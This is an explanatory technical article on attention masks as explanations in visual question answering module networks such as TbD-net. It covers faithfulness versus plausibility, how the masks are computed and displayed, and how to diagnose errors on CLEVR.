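# Attention masks as explanations of step-by-step visual reasoning

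## What attention masks are and what they could be evidence of

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed a free-form version of the task and released about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers.

Some models answer such questions in steps. One step finds a sphere, say, another moves to the region beside it, and so on until a last step produces the answer. At each step one can draw a heat map over the image. The map is a picture of an attention mask, which is a grid of numbers with one number for each cell of the image; a high number means that the step attends strongly to that place. (Programmers use the same phrase for the device that hides some tokens from others inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. That is a different thing.)

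A network that returns only the word "brown" gives its user no way to check how it reached that answer. If it also returns an attention mask for each step, the user can compare the masks with the image and see where the network attended. It is less clear what this comparison proves, because a mask may cover exactly the right object even though the network based its answer on something else.

### One question, step by step

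Visual reasoning is hard to study with photographs because a model can often guess the answer. People tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when the ground is covered in snow, so a model that has learned this pattern can answer "snow" without the picture. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and introduces a synthetic dataset built to make such guessing harder. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

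CLEVR contains 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million automatically generated questions. Each image shows three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, either large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colors. Every image comes with a complete record of its objects, their attributes and their positions. Every question comes with a program, an arrangement of simple functions that yields the answer when run on that record.

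Consider the question "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", which Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, use to introduce their model. In CLEVR's notation its program reads as follows, from the inside out:

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_material(metal, filter_size(large, scene()))))))))`

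The function `scene` returns all the objects, each `filter` keeps those with a given attribute, and `unique` checks that exactly one is left. `relate` then returns the objects to the right of that one.

A module network runs a similar program on the image itself, without the record. It replaces the functions with modules, small neural networks that are each meant to perform one named step, such as finding metal objects. CLEVR's `filter_material(metal)` returns the metal objects by definition, whereas a module with the same name does whatever it learned to do in training. The designer chooses the module's label, and it may not match what the module does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about labels on internal components generally.

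Suppose that the image shows a large metal sphere near the middle. To its left are a large metal cylinder, a large rubber sphere and a small gray cube; to its right are a small metal sphere and a small brown cube. Both cubes are rubber. The masks should then develop like this:

| Step | What the mask should mark |
|---|---|
| find large things | the large metal sphere, the cylinder, the rubber sphere |
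| keep the metal ones | the large metal sphere, the cylinder |
| keep the spheres | the large metal sphere |
| move to the right | the small metal sphere, the brown cube |
| keep the cubes | the brown cube |
| read off the color | no mask; the output leads to the answer "brown" |

Even this simple case can be misread. The step for metal works only on the objects that the step for size kept, so its mask should omit the small metal sphere. A viewer who expects every metal object to be highlighted will mistake this omission for an error. The step for "right" is ambiguous because CLEVR's function returns a set of objects, while the corresponding module of Mascharka and colleagues highlights the whole region on that side, including bare floor. Anyone judging whether a mask is correct must first decide which of the two it should show.

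A correct answer is weak evidence about the masks that came before it. If the gray cube in the example were brown as well, the answer would be "brown" whether or not the model had found the sphere. Johnson and colleagues measured how much of each question a model needs by removing functions from its program for as long as the answer stayed the same. They called what remained the effective question. The accuracy of the models they tested appeared unrelated to the full length of a question, but it fell as the effective question grew longer.

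### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that authors often conflate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's answer. It can have either quality without the other. For instance, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the reasoning of the model whose decision they are supposed to explain.

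Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Two of their guidelines apply to masks. People's judgments of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot establish its faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with a human-supplied correct solution cannot establish faithfulness either, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well. Suppose the model in the example answers "gray" and its last mask lies on the gray cube. That mask is wrong as a solution to the question but may be a faithful explanation of the model's answer, and someone trying to repair the model would want to see it.

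Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the argument that an explanation must be faithful because the designers built it into the model. They hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified, and note that attention was considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on it. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

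Heat maps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption the same authors describe without endorsing. The parts do not contribute independently in the running question, where the brown cube matters only because of where the sphere stands. Using a separate mask for each step reduces this problem, since the sphere and the cube no longer have to be highlighted in the same picture, but the assumption still applies within each step.

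Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simplifies the model and will diverge from it on some inputs. The degree of faithfulness could vary across models, tasks, or regions of the input space. Applied to masks, this would allow someone to rely on them for questions about a single object but not for questions about spatial relations, or to rely on them only where the objects are far apart. Jacovi and Goldberg did not provide a way to measure the degree of faithfulness, and they called on other researchers to develop one.

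Gauderis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's own. They hold that this match is approximate and relative to a stated range of data. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ across tasks and models.

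### Three claims that a mask may seem to support

Suppose that the mask for "keep the spheres" sits neatly on the large metal sphere. A person looking at it might conclude any of the following:

- The mask marks the object that the step names.
- Later steps use the mask, so that a different mask could have led to a different answer.
- Nothing else carries the information past the mask. In other words, the mask is a bottleneck, a point in the model through which all information for later steps must pass.

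A reader can tell from the picture only whether the mask marks the right object. The other two statements are about what happens to the mask afterwards, which the picture does not show.

A mask can be correct even if later steps don't use it. Suppose the module for "move to the right" highlights the right half of the image whatever mask it receives. In the example, the brown cube is in that half and the gray one is not, so the model answers "brown". It would give the same answer if the preceding mask highlighted the cylinder instead of the sphere. This case is hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues found that some CLEVR questions can be answered with this shortcut. When they excluded those questions, their best model did significantly worse at naming attributes. Mascharka and colleagues raised a related objection, that networks in which attention is optional can learn not to use the attended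 region at all.

Later steps may use the mask but also draw on another source. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first module networks, which combined the modules' output with the prediction of a second network that read only the question. The designers wanted this second network because it is reasonable to guess that a bear is brown when the image is poor. As a result, even a mask squarely on the bear does not show whether the answer "brown" came from the image or from the question.

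A module may also be able to bypass the mask by using the image directly. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* that a counting module with access to image features (the numbers a vision network computes for each part of the picture) can learn to do the finding and filtering itself. Even the 2018 network of Mascharka and colleagues, which passes only masks from one visual step to the next, also gives most modules image features. Whether a module can use these features to bypass the mask depends on how it combines the two inputs.

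In the opposite failure, a module marks the wrong things but its output may still affect the answer. Subramanian and colleagues describe a model that had to judge the sentence "All the dogs are black" against photographs. It correctly answered "False", but its module for finding dogs missed one of them, because a single module had come to do both the finding of dogs and the selecting of black ones. They use the term "module-wise faithfulness" for how closely each module's output matches the output its name describes. This measures whether the marking is correct, so a high score does not by itself establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

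The claim a person needs to establish depends on their purpose. Masks that mark the right objects may be enough to show that a model can tell metal from rubber. Saying that the model answered "brown" because of this particular cube requires evidence that the later steps used the mask. Ruling out any influence from the rest of the image or the question requires showing that the mask is a bottleneck, which is a much stronger claim.

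### From module networks to vision-language models

In 2015 Andreas and colleagues used a grammatical parser to turn each question into a layout of modules, which mostly passed each other attention over the image. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts the attention upward from the circles, a fourth finds where that overlaps with the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. The approach did poorly on CLEVR's longer questions, where Mascharka and colleagues list its accuracy as 72.1%. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues replaced the parser with a network that learned to write the layouts as programs, and they used one generic design for all modules of the same kind. Accuracy rose to 96.9%, compared with 92.6% for human workers on a sample of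 the questions.

The 2017 modules passed one another stacks of feature maps instead of masks, with many numbers per cell, which nobody can read as a picture. To show where the model attended, its designers had to compute how sensitive the answer scores were to each place in the final map. Mascharka and colleagues found this method unreliable for intermediate steps, because the picture of an earlier step changed when they replaced a last module that identifies a color with one that identifies a size. Their 2018 network used masks again and reached 99.1% accuracy, which showed that a readable model did not have to be less accurate.

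Module networks of this kind are no longer the usual approach. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, describe two developments that have largely replaced them. One is the large vision-language model (VLM), a transformer that takes image and text tokens and writes text. The other is a system in which a language model acts as a controller and calls ready-made tools such as object detectors. In two such systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, the controller writes a short program for each question. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) traces both back to module networks. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now extends to June 2026, follows the field from language models that split up a question, through tool use, to VLMs that reason in written steps and return to parts of the image as they go.

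Vision-language models (VLMs) handle a far wider range of images and questions than the older networks. Sarkar and colleagues consider VLMs' reasoning traces less certain to be faithful, and observe that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Masks now come mostly from attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer mixes information from other tokens into the current one. In the older networks, a mask could be checked against the name of its module, such as one for metal objects. A VLM's attention map has no such label, so the reader must first decide what it was supposed to mark.

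## How to get a mask from every reasoning step

Most modules in the Transparency by Design network (TbD-net), which Mascharka and colleagues introduced in 2018, output only a mask. Getting the masks therefore only requires running the modules in the order of the program, saving each output and plotting it. The code they released with the network returns the chain of masks along with the answer. A user can also run a single module, such as the one for metal, on an image without asking a question.

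To interpret the mask a module produces, one has to know how the module used the mask it received. If the incoming mask is zero at a cell, some modules lose access to the image features there, while others do not.

### The modules of TbD-net

Before any module runs, a pretrained image-recognition network, ResNet-101, turns the image into a grid of features. A small network called the stem then reduces these to 128 numbers per cell. The grid has 14×14 cells in the first version of TbD-net and 28×28 in the final one. Below, `F` stands for these features and `m` for the incoming mask, which covers the same grid. Training uses images, programs and answers, but no correct masks.

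| Module | Example | Output | Does a zero in the incoming mask block the image features there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | keep the metal things | mask | yes |
| And | left of x and right of y | mask | uses no image features |
| Or | left of x or right of y | mask | uses no image features |
| Relate | move to the right | mask | yes |
| Same | things of the same color as x | mask | no |
| Query | read off the color; count | features | yes |
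| Compare | are the two sizes equal? | features | receives no mask |

Each `filter` function in a program, such as `filter_material(metal)`, has its own Attention module with its own weights. The module computes

`new mask = σ(conv1×1(ReLU(conv3×3(ReLU(conv3×3(F × m))))))`

The innermost step multiplies all 128 features in a cell by the mask's value there. Each of the two 3×3 convolutions that follow computes a cell's new features as weighted sums over the cell and its eight neighbors, and ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The 1×1 convolution combines the 128 features in each cell into a score `s`, and the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a value between 0 and 1. The first Attention module in a program receives a mask of ones, which leaves the features unchanged.

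Where the mask is zero, the features become zero too. In the running question, the module for metal cannot use the features at the small metal sphere if the module for size gave those cells a zero. In practice, this blocking is imperfect. A sigmoid comes close to zero without reaching it, so a cell with the value 0.02 still passes on its features at a fiftieth of their strength, and later layers can amplify them. ResNet also computes each cell's features from a patch of the image much larger than the cell, so traces of a blocked object may remain in the features of neighboring cells. Finally, the two 3×3 convolutions together draw on a window of 5×5 cells, so the module can place attention on a cell where the incoming mask had none.

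And and Or have nothing to learn. And takes the smaller of two mask values in each cell, and Or takes the larger. Consider a question about the color of a large object that lies between a green thing on its left and a metal sphere on its right. One chain of modules produces a mask for "left", another produces a mask for "right", and And combines them. With one value per object for simplicity, three objects might give:

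| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the sphere | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Right of the green thing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| And (minimum) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Or (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the third object stays bright under And. Multiplying the masks would give 0.09, 0.18 and 0.72, which also singles out the third object but dims it. A zero in either mask makes the output of And zero, while Or replaces it with the other mask's value. Neither And nor Or receives image features, so there are none to block. Both rules are fixed, so a mistake in their output must come from one of the incoming masks.

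Relate shifts attention from an object to the region on one side of it. Like Attention, it starts with `F × m`. An ordinary 3×3 convolution reaches only adjacent cells, which is not far enough for "right of". Relate therefore uses five dilated 3×3 convolutions, with inputs spaced 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1 cells apart, followed by a 1×1 convolution and a sigmoid.

The spacings add up to a reach of 16 cells in every direction, enough to cover a 14×14 grid from any cell. On the 28×28 grid, however, cells at the far right are out of reach of an object at the far left. Mascharka and colleagues describe the module as covering the entire image and do not discuss this limit. Their 28×28 network was more accurate than their 14×14 one, so the limit can't have hurt accuracy much on CLEVR. It could still explain why a Relate mask looks wrong far from its starting object.

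The zeros also explain why Relate highlights bare floor. When the incoming mask covers only the sphere, the module has almost no features from the area to the sphere's right, so it can only mark that region and cannot pick out the objects there. The next Attention module receives the full features from the stem again and finds the cube within the region.

Same handles phrases such as "the same color as the small cube". It finds the cell with the highest value in the incoming mask and takes the 128 features there as a reference, `r`. It then multiplies the features of every cell by the reference, number by number, an operation the designers call cross-correlation. A 1×1 convolution and a sigmoid turn the products into a mask. For a cell `p`, with learned weights `w` and `v` and a constant `b`, this amounts to

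`new mask(p) = σ(w₁r₁F₁(p) + … + w₁₂₈r₁₂₈F₁₂₈(p) + v·m(p) + b)`

If the seventh feature is high for blue things, the product `r₇F₇(p)` is high only where both the reference and the cell are blue, and a module for "same color" can learn a large `w₇`. The term with `m(p)` lets the module leave out the reference object, because in CLEVR an object does not count as the same color as itself. Mascharka and colleagues first tried a design like Relate's. It performed poorly, and they suspected this was because it could not keep track of which object was the reference.

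Same compares a reference object with the rest of the image, so a zero in the incoming mask doesn't exclude that area from the comparison. The module takes its reference from the single cell with the highest value in the mask. If the incoming mask has 0.80 on a blue sphere and 0.79 on a red cube, both objects look bright when the mask is displayed, but the module finds matches only for the sphere.

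Query also starts with `F × m` but stops after two 3×3 convolutions with ReLU, so its output still has 128 numbers per cell and can't be drawn as a single grid. Query modules read off properties, count objects and check whether any exist. Compare joins the outputs of two Query modules and processes them with three more convolutions. A classifier then turns the last grid of features into a probability for each possible answer.

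The last steps of a program therefore have no mask. The running question produces five masks, followed by a Query. "Are the cube and the metal sphere the same size?" ends in two Query modules and a Compare, so a reader can check whether the network found both objects but not how it judged their sizes. Mascharka and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because a notion like "what shape" has no location to highlight. That is a good reason not to draw a mask, but it leaves errors in these steps hidden. For example, the network can mark exactly three objects and then answer "four", with no mask to show how it got that number.

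CLEVR's `unique` function has no counterpart among the seven module types either, so if a mask covers two spheres where the question assumes one, the next module runs on both.

### Sigmoid and softmax

Many earlier attention models applied a softmax to the image instead of a sigmoid. A softmax computes e^s for each cell and divides it by the sum of e^s over all cells, so the values always add up to 1. Mascharka and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a model that looks for cars. If the image contains one car, the model should ideally give 1.0 to the car's region and 0 to the rest. With two cars, a softmax can give them only 0.5 each, although each is as clearly a car as the single one was.

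The effect is easy to reproduce. Take a 14×14 grid in which each car fills one cell and has a score of 5, while every other cell has a score of −5:

| | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| One car: value at the car | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Two cars: value at each car | 0.993 | 0.498 |
| No car: value at every cell | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| A car in every cell: value at every cell | 0.993 | 0.005 |

The last two rows show the extreme case, in which a softmax gives the same map for an empty image and a full one. A softmax also makes a large object look fainter than a small one, because a car that covers twenty cells can get at most 0.05 per cell on average. With a sigmoid, each cell's value depends only on its own score, so a reader can compare values across images.

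The car example adapts an argument about counting from *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018). Many models average the image features into one vector, using attention weights that sum to 1. If a cat has the feature vector `v`, an image with one cat gives `1.0v`, and an image with two identical cats gives `0.5v + 0.5v`, which is also `v`. The rest of the network cannot recover the number of cats from that vector. If the weights were not normalized, two cats would give `2v` and ten cats `10v`.

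Whether a sigmoid helps with accuracy is less clear. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the argument but cites evidence that a sigmoid did not improve counting and slightly lowered accuracy on other questions. In *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, Hudson and Manning (2018) report 97.1% accuracy on CLEVR counting questions for a network that uses a softmax, compared with 97.6% for TbD-net. The main reason to use a sigmoid is that people can read the result. But it also has a drawback for readers, because the cells' values no longer have to sum to a fixed total and so nothing forces the background toward zero. The first TbD-net put faint attention on empty floor until its designers added a penalty for it.

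### Masks in other networks

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, also built a network whose modules exchange masks. It has one general `find` module where TbD-net has separate modules for red, metal and so on. A weighted mixture of the question's words determines what `find` looks for. These word weights can also be drawn as a map, and they sometimes explain an odd mask. In one example, when `find` was looking for a red metallic thing, the mixture also gave weight to the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that the module searched mainly in the left half of the image because the next step would move to the right of the object. A viewer who expected the mask to cover every red metallic thing would take this for a mistake.

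Mascharka and colleagues object that using the attention is optional in this network. The published formulas support the objection for some modules only:

- `relocate`, the counterpart of Relate, condenses the region under the incoming mask into one vector and combines it with features from the whole image. A zero in the mask does not block the image features there, and the module could learn to find its target from the image and the words alone.
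- `filter` runs `find` on the whole image and takes the minimum of the result and the incoming mask. The features at a zero still reach `find`, but the output there cannot rise above zero. TbD-net's Attention module offers no such guarantee.
- `count` and `exist` receive the values of the mask, plus its minimum and maximum, and no image features at all. Here the mask is a stricter bottleneck than in TbD-net, whose counting module also gets the features under the mask.

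Hu and colleagues report that their stricter network answers only 68.5% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly, but it also differs from TbD-net in its image features and its coarser 15×10 grid, so the strictness may not explain the low score. Unlike in TbD-net, the formulas for `find` and `relocate` end in a convolution without a sigmoid. Mask values can therefore fall outside the range 0 to 1, and anyone drawing the masks has to choose a display range.

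The same group's next network, described in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018), runs every module at every step instead of picking one, and averages the results using weights that add up to 1. If a step has weights of 0.7 for `Filter` and 0.3 for `Transform`, its mask is a blend of the two outputs, and a reader needs the weights to interpret it. When one weight is close to 1, the mask can be read as that module's output. Hu and colleagues noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether the maps from multi-step networks meant anything to people. In their own evaluation, people understood this network better than the others tested and could better predict when it would succeed or fail.

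The MAC network of Hudson and Manning has no named modules. It runs 12 identical steps on every CLEVR question. Each step puts softmax weights on the words of the question and then on a 14×14 grid over the image. The image weights depend on the words the step selected and on the results so far. The network averages the image features with these weights and merges the average into its memory, a vector of 512 numbers. The next step receives this memory instead of a mask.

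Every step has a map over the image, and the word weights have to serve as its label. In one of the published examples, the maps move from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left and then to a yellow cylinder, and they don't highlight the other red rubber objects. Hudson and Manning call this strong evidence that the network follows relations between objects. But they picked the examples themselves, and in other examples the early steps give most weight to words such as "many" or "or". These words don't refer to any place in the image, so no one can say what the correct map would be.

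The maps also don't control all the information that reaches the answer. A zero in the fifth step's map does not remove anything that the memory absorbed at the second step. The classifier that produces the answer receives the question as well as the final memory, so it can use patterns in the question directly. Connecting the question to the classifier improved accuracy by 19.8% when the designers trained the model on a tenth of the data.

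In an optional version of the network, a gate at each step controls how much of the old memory to keep, so some maps may belong to steps that contributed almost nothing. If the gate keeps 98% of the old memory, the new memory counts for only 2%. The map for that step still looks as definite as any other, because its softmax weights add up to 1 whatever the gate value. Anyone who draws maps from this version should print the gate values next to them.

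### Gradient maps

Johnson and colleagues' 2017 network has no masks to save, and the heat maps they drew for it are gradient maps. A gradient measures how much an output would change after a very small change to an input. They added up the scores of all the answers, computed the gradient of this sum with respect to the last feature map before the classifier, and plotted the gradient's size at each cell. To illustrate several reasoning steps, they ran a series of questions, each with one more module than the last, and drew the final map for each question. The maps therefore come from separate runs, although they look like the stages of one computation.

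The map of an intermediate step in a single run also depends on all the later modules, because the gradient is calculated backward through them. This explains why the map of an earlier step changed when Mascharka and colleagues swapped only the last module.

Suppose a step outputs the value 1 at each of two cells, A and B. A later color module computes the score 3A + B, and a size module computes A + 4B. The gradient is (3, 1) with the color module and (1, 4) with the size module. Replacing the color module with the size module moves the bright spot from A to B, although the step's output is (1, 1) both times.

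A gradient map still shows where the answer scores are sensitive to a step's output, which is evidence about whether later steps use that output. It misleads only if read as a picture of what the step itself found. A mask in TbD-net does not have this problem, because the network computes it before any later module runs.

### Drawing the masks

A mask has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. The released TbD-net code enlarges masks to 224×224 pixels, so each cell becomes a block 16 pixels wide on the 14×14 grid and 8 pixels wide on the 28×28 grid. Nearest-neighbor enlargement leaves the blocks visible. Smooth interpolation turns them into rounded blobs that can seem to follow an object's outline, a detail the mask doesn't contain. Mascharka and colleagues show the outputs of individual modules without smoothing. Unsmoothed masks are better for judging whether a mask separates two neighboring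 objects, because smoothing can merge them.

Laying a half-transparent mask over a color image also mixes the mask's colors with those of the objects. The released code first converts the image to gray. Bright and dark objects still affect the result, so it helps to show the mask on its own as well.

The choice of color scale can change what a viewer concludes. A fixed scale uses the darkest color for 0 and the brightest for 1 in every map. Rescaling uses them for the lowest and highest values in each individual map:

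`plotted value = 255 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)`

Here are two masks with three cells each, one nearly empty and one with a clear find:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty mask | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| – plotted on a fixed scale | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| – plotted after rescaling | 0 | 64 | 255 |
| Mask with a clear find | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| – plotted on a fixed scale | 3 | 64 | 247 |
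| – plotted after rescaling | 0 | 64 | 255 |

Rescaling can make a nearly empty mask look identical to one with strong attention. For example, if the question is "Are there any purple things?" and the image contains none, a network that works well produces a nearly empty mask and answers "no". The rescaled mask has a bright spot, so a viewer would conclude that the network found something purple and then ignored it. Rescaling can also hide attention. If all the values in a mask lie between 0.90 and 0.99, the cells with a value of 0.90 appear in the darkest color.

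According to Mascharka and colleagues, one notebook in the released TbD-net code generates all the figures in their paper. That notebook enlarges each mask with `imresize`, a function from the Python library SciPy. According to SciPy's documentation, `imresize` also rescales the values, by default so that the array's minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 255. If the published figures came from this code, they show which cells in a mask had the highest values but not how high those values were.

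SciPy has deprecated `imresize`, so running the notebook today will probably require a replacement. Replacing it does not by itself prevent rescaling, because Matplotlib, which draws the picture, also rescales each map unless the user sets the limits. For TbD-net the right limits are 0 and 1. Softmax maps would be almost black on that scale, since an even spread over 14×14 cells gives each cell only 0.005. For softmax maps, one can instead use the same upper limit for all the steps of a question and print each map's maximum beside it.

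Mascharka and colleagues drew all their masks with a perceptually uniform color map, in which equal differences in value look equally large. In a rainbow color map, values that rise evenly can appear to jump where one hue changes to the next, and a viewer may mistake the jump for the edge of an object. A uniform color map does not undo rescaling, so the highest value in a rescaled mask still gets the brightest color, even if it was only 0.05 before rescaling.

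## Tracing a wrong answer back through the masks

When a module network gives a wrong answer, its masks can help a user locate the faulty step. The user first checks the program, then looks for the first mask that does not highlight what its step describes. The fault may be in that module, in the mask it received, or in the last steps, which have no masks.

### The procedure

Suppose the network answers "gray" to the running question about the cube to the right of the large metal sphere. The gray cube is to the left of the sphere, and the brown one is to the right.

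The program is the first thing to check because a wrong program can lead to a wrong answer even when every mask is correct. TbD-net uses the network of Johnson and colleagues to translate each question into a program. If that network produced "left" where the question has "right", the modules would correctly find the gray cube. A user can compare the program with the question by eye. If the dataset supplies the correct program, the user can also run the modules with it and see whether the answer changes.

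If the program is right, the user goes through the masks in order, comparing each one with the mask its module received as well as with the module's name. Suppose the gray cube stands between the large rubber sphere and the large metal sphere, and the module for metal fails to remove the rubber sphere:

| Step | Correct mask | Actual mask | Did the module do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| find large things | both large spheres, the cylinder | the same | yes |
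| keep the metal ones | the metal sphere, the cylinder | both large spheres, the cylinder | no |
| keep the spheres | the metal sphere | both large spheres | yes |
| move to the right | the region right of the metal sphere | the region right of the rubber sphere | yes |
| keep the cubes | the brown cube | both cubes | yes |

Four masks are wrong, but only the module for metal made a mistake. Someone who looked only at the last mask would blame the module for cubes.

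The first mask that looks wrong may not come from a faulty module, because the module could have received a flawed mask that looked fine. Faint attention in the incoming mask is easy to miss but can still let features through. To check, the user can replace the incoming mask with one drawn by hand, with 1 on the right objects and 0 elsewhere, and run the module again. If the output is now correct, an earlier step was at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies in the module or in the image features. All the modules share those features, so the features are the more likely cause when several modules fail at the same place.

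A wrong mask may not have caused the wrong answer. To check, the user can correct the mask for metal by hand and run the remaining steps. If the answer changes to "brown", that mask explains the error. If the answer is still "gray", at least one later step is also faulty.

If every mask is right but the answer is wrong, the error must come from a Query or Compare module or from the classifier. Giving the Query module a mask without faint stray attention will show whether that attention caused the error, but the masks can't narrow down the source any further.

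Vision-language models can fail in the same way. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes tests with altered images, such as a dog with three legs. The study mapped Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to each image as the model produced its answer. The map often covered the right details, including the animals' legs, but the answer was still wrong. In those cases, checking the map would not reveal the error.

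### Three faults in TbD-net

Mascharka and colleagues used masks to find three faults in their own network. The first was noise. When the module for large things ran on an image, it gave high attention to the large objects and none to the small ones, but it also put a little attention on the empty background. The researchers suspected that training never pushed those background values to zero because they did no harm, since the background contains no objects and the later Query modules could ignore it.

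They used an L1 penalty, which adds 2.5×10⁻⁷ times the sum of the mask values to the training loss. The background noise in the masks faded, while the objects stayed bright. For example, if a 14×14 mask has the value 1 in four cells and 0.05 in the other 192, the values sum to 13.6 and the penalty is 0.0000034. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, roughly 3,000 times as much. A penalty this small can remove attention that makes no difference to the answer, but it can hardly reduce attention that does.

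The second fault was the coarse feature grid. In one example, the network had to identify the shape of an object behind a blue rubber object and in front of a large cyan rubber cylinder. With a 14×14 grid, the mask covered this narrow region only roughly, and the network misclassified the object as a sphere. With a 28×28 grid, the mask was finer and the network correctly identified a cylinder. Retraining a single module could not have fixed this, because no module can mark an area smaller than one grid cell.

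The table gives the accuracy on CLEVR's test questions after each change:

| Version | All questions | Counting questions | Wrong answers per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14, no penalty | 98.7% | 96.8% | 130 |
| 14×14, with penalty | 98.5% | 96.5% | 150 |
| 28×28, with penalty | 99.1% | 97.6% | 90 |

The penalty made the masks easier to read, but the network's accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The drop is small but perhaps real, since accuracy across five training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. The penalty and the finer grid together raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%, but the gain came only with the finer grid. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the designers worked, wrote that the improvement came from refining the model after the masks let them see where things went wrong.

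Performance improved most on counting questions, which makes sense if the coarse grid had been merging neighboring objects. However, Mascharka and colleagues got the finer grid by taking features from an earlier layer of ResNet, so the features changed along with the resolution, and some of the improvement may have come from that.

The third fault appeared on CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that tests a model on new combinations of shape and color. Condition A limits cubes to four of the eight colors (blue, brown, gray and yellow) and cylinders to the other four (cyan, green, purple and red). Condition B swaps the two sets of colors. After training only on condition A, TbD-net answered 98.8% of the questions correctly in that condition but 75.4% in condition B.

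The masks showed that the network went wrong because it had learned to recognize shapes partly by their color. In an image with both familiar and new combinations of shape and color, the module for cubes marked a gray and a blue cube, missed a cyan cube, and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The network had not learned to rely on shape when recognizing color. The module for brown things correctly marked a brown cylinder, although the network had never seen one in training.

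Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often the network identified each property correctly. They also trained it further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from condition B:

| | Trained on A only | After further training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, condition A | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers, condition B | 75.4% | 96.3% |
| Probability of identifying the shape, A | 0.90 | 0.77 |
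| Probability of identifying the shape, B | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Probability of identifying the color, A | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Probability of identifying the color, B | 0.84 | 0.86 |

CLEVR has three shapes, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. A probability of 0.22 is lower than that, which suggests that the unfamiliar colors misled the network. The further training largely fixed the problem, but it also lowered the probability of identifying the shape in familiar pairings from 0.90 to 0.77, while the share of correct answers for those pairings fell by only 1.9 points.

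This is the clearest of the three diagnoses, because the accuracy of 75.4% alone would not show whether the network had trouble with shapes, colors or both. It was also the easiest to make, since the dataset was built to expose this kind of fault and the designers knew what to look for. The designers chose the example images for all three faults, so the examples show that masks can reveal a fault, but not how often they do.

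### Whether people feel that they understand

Mascharka and colleagues had built the modules and knew what each one was supposed to do. Several studies have tested whether maps also help people who did not build the model. Their results are easy to confuse, because feeling that one understands a model, predicting its answers and noticing when an answer is wrong are different things.

In 2018, Hu and colleagues showed crowd workers the image maps, highlighted words and final answers of three networks. The workers rated 200 examples from each network on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). Hu and colleagues' own stack network, which averages the outputs of named modules, scored 3.47 when trained with correct programs and 3.33 when trained without them. The MAC network, which has no named modules, scored 2.46. Named steps probably helped, but the comparison also favored the stack network because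 it usually needed fewer steps than the 12 that MAC always showed.

People also find a map more helpful when it marks the correct region. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) studied a model that gives image coordinates with its written reasoning steps. Participants judged that 72.8% of the coordinates pointed to the region the step described. On a five-point scale, they rated the highlighted regions 3.81 for helpfulness when the location was correct and 2.26 when it was not. These ratings don't measure whether the regions helped anyone decide if the final answer was right.

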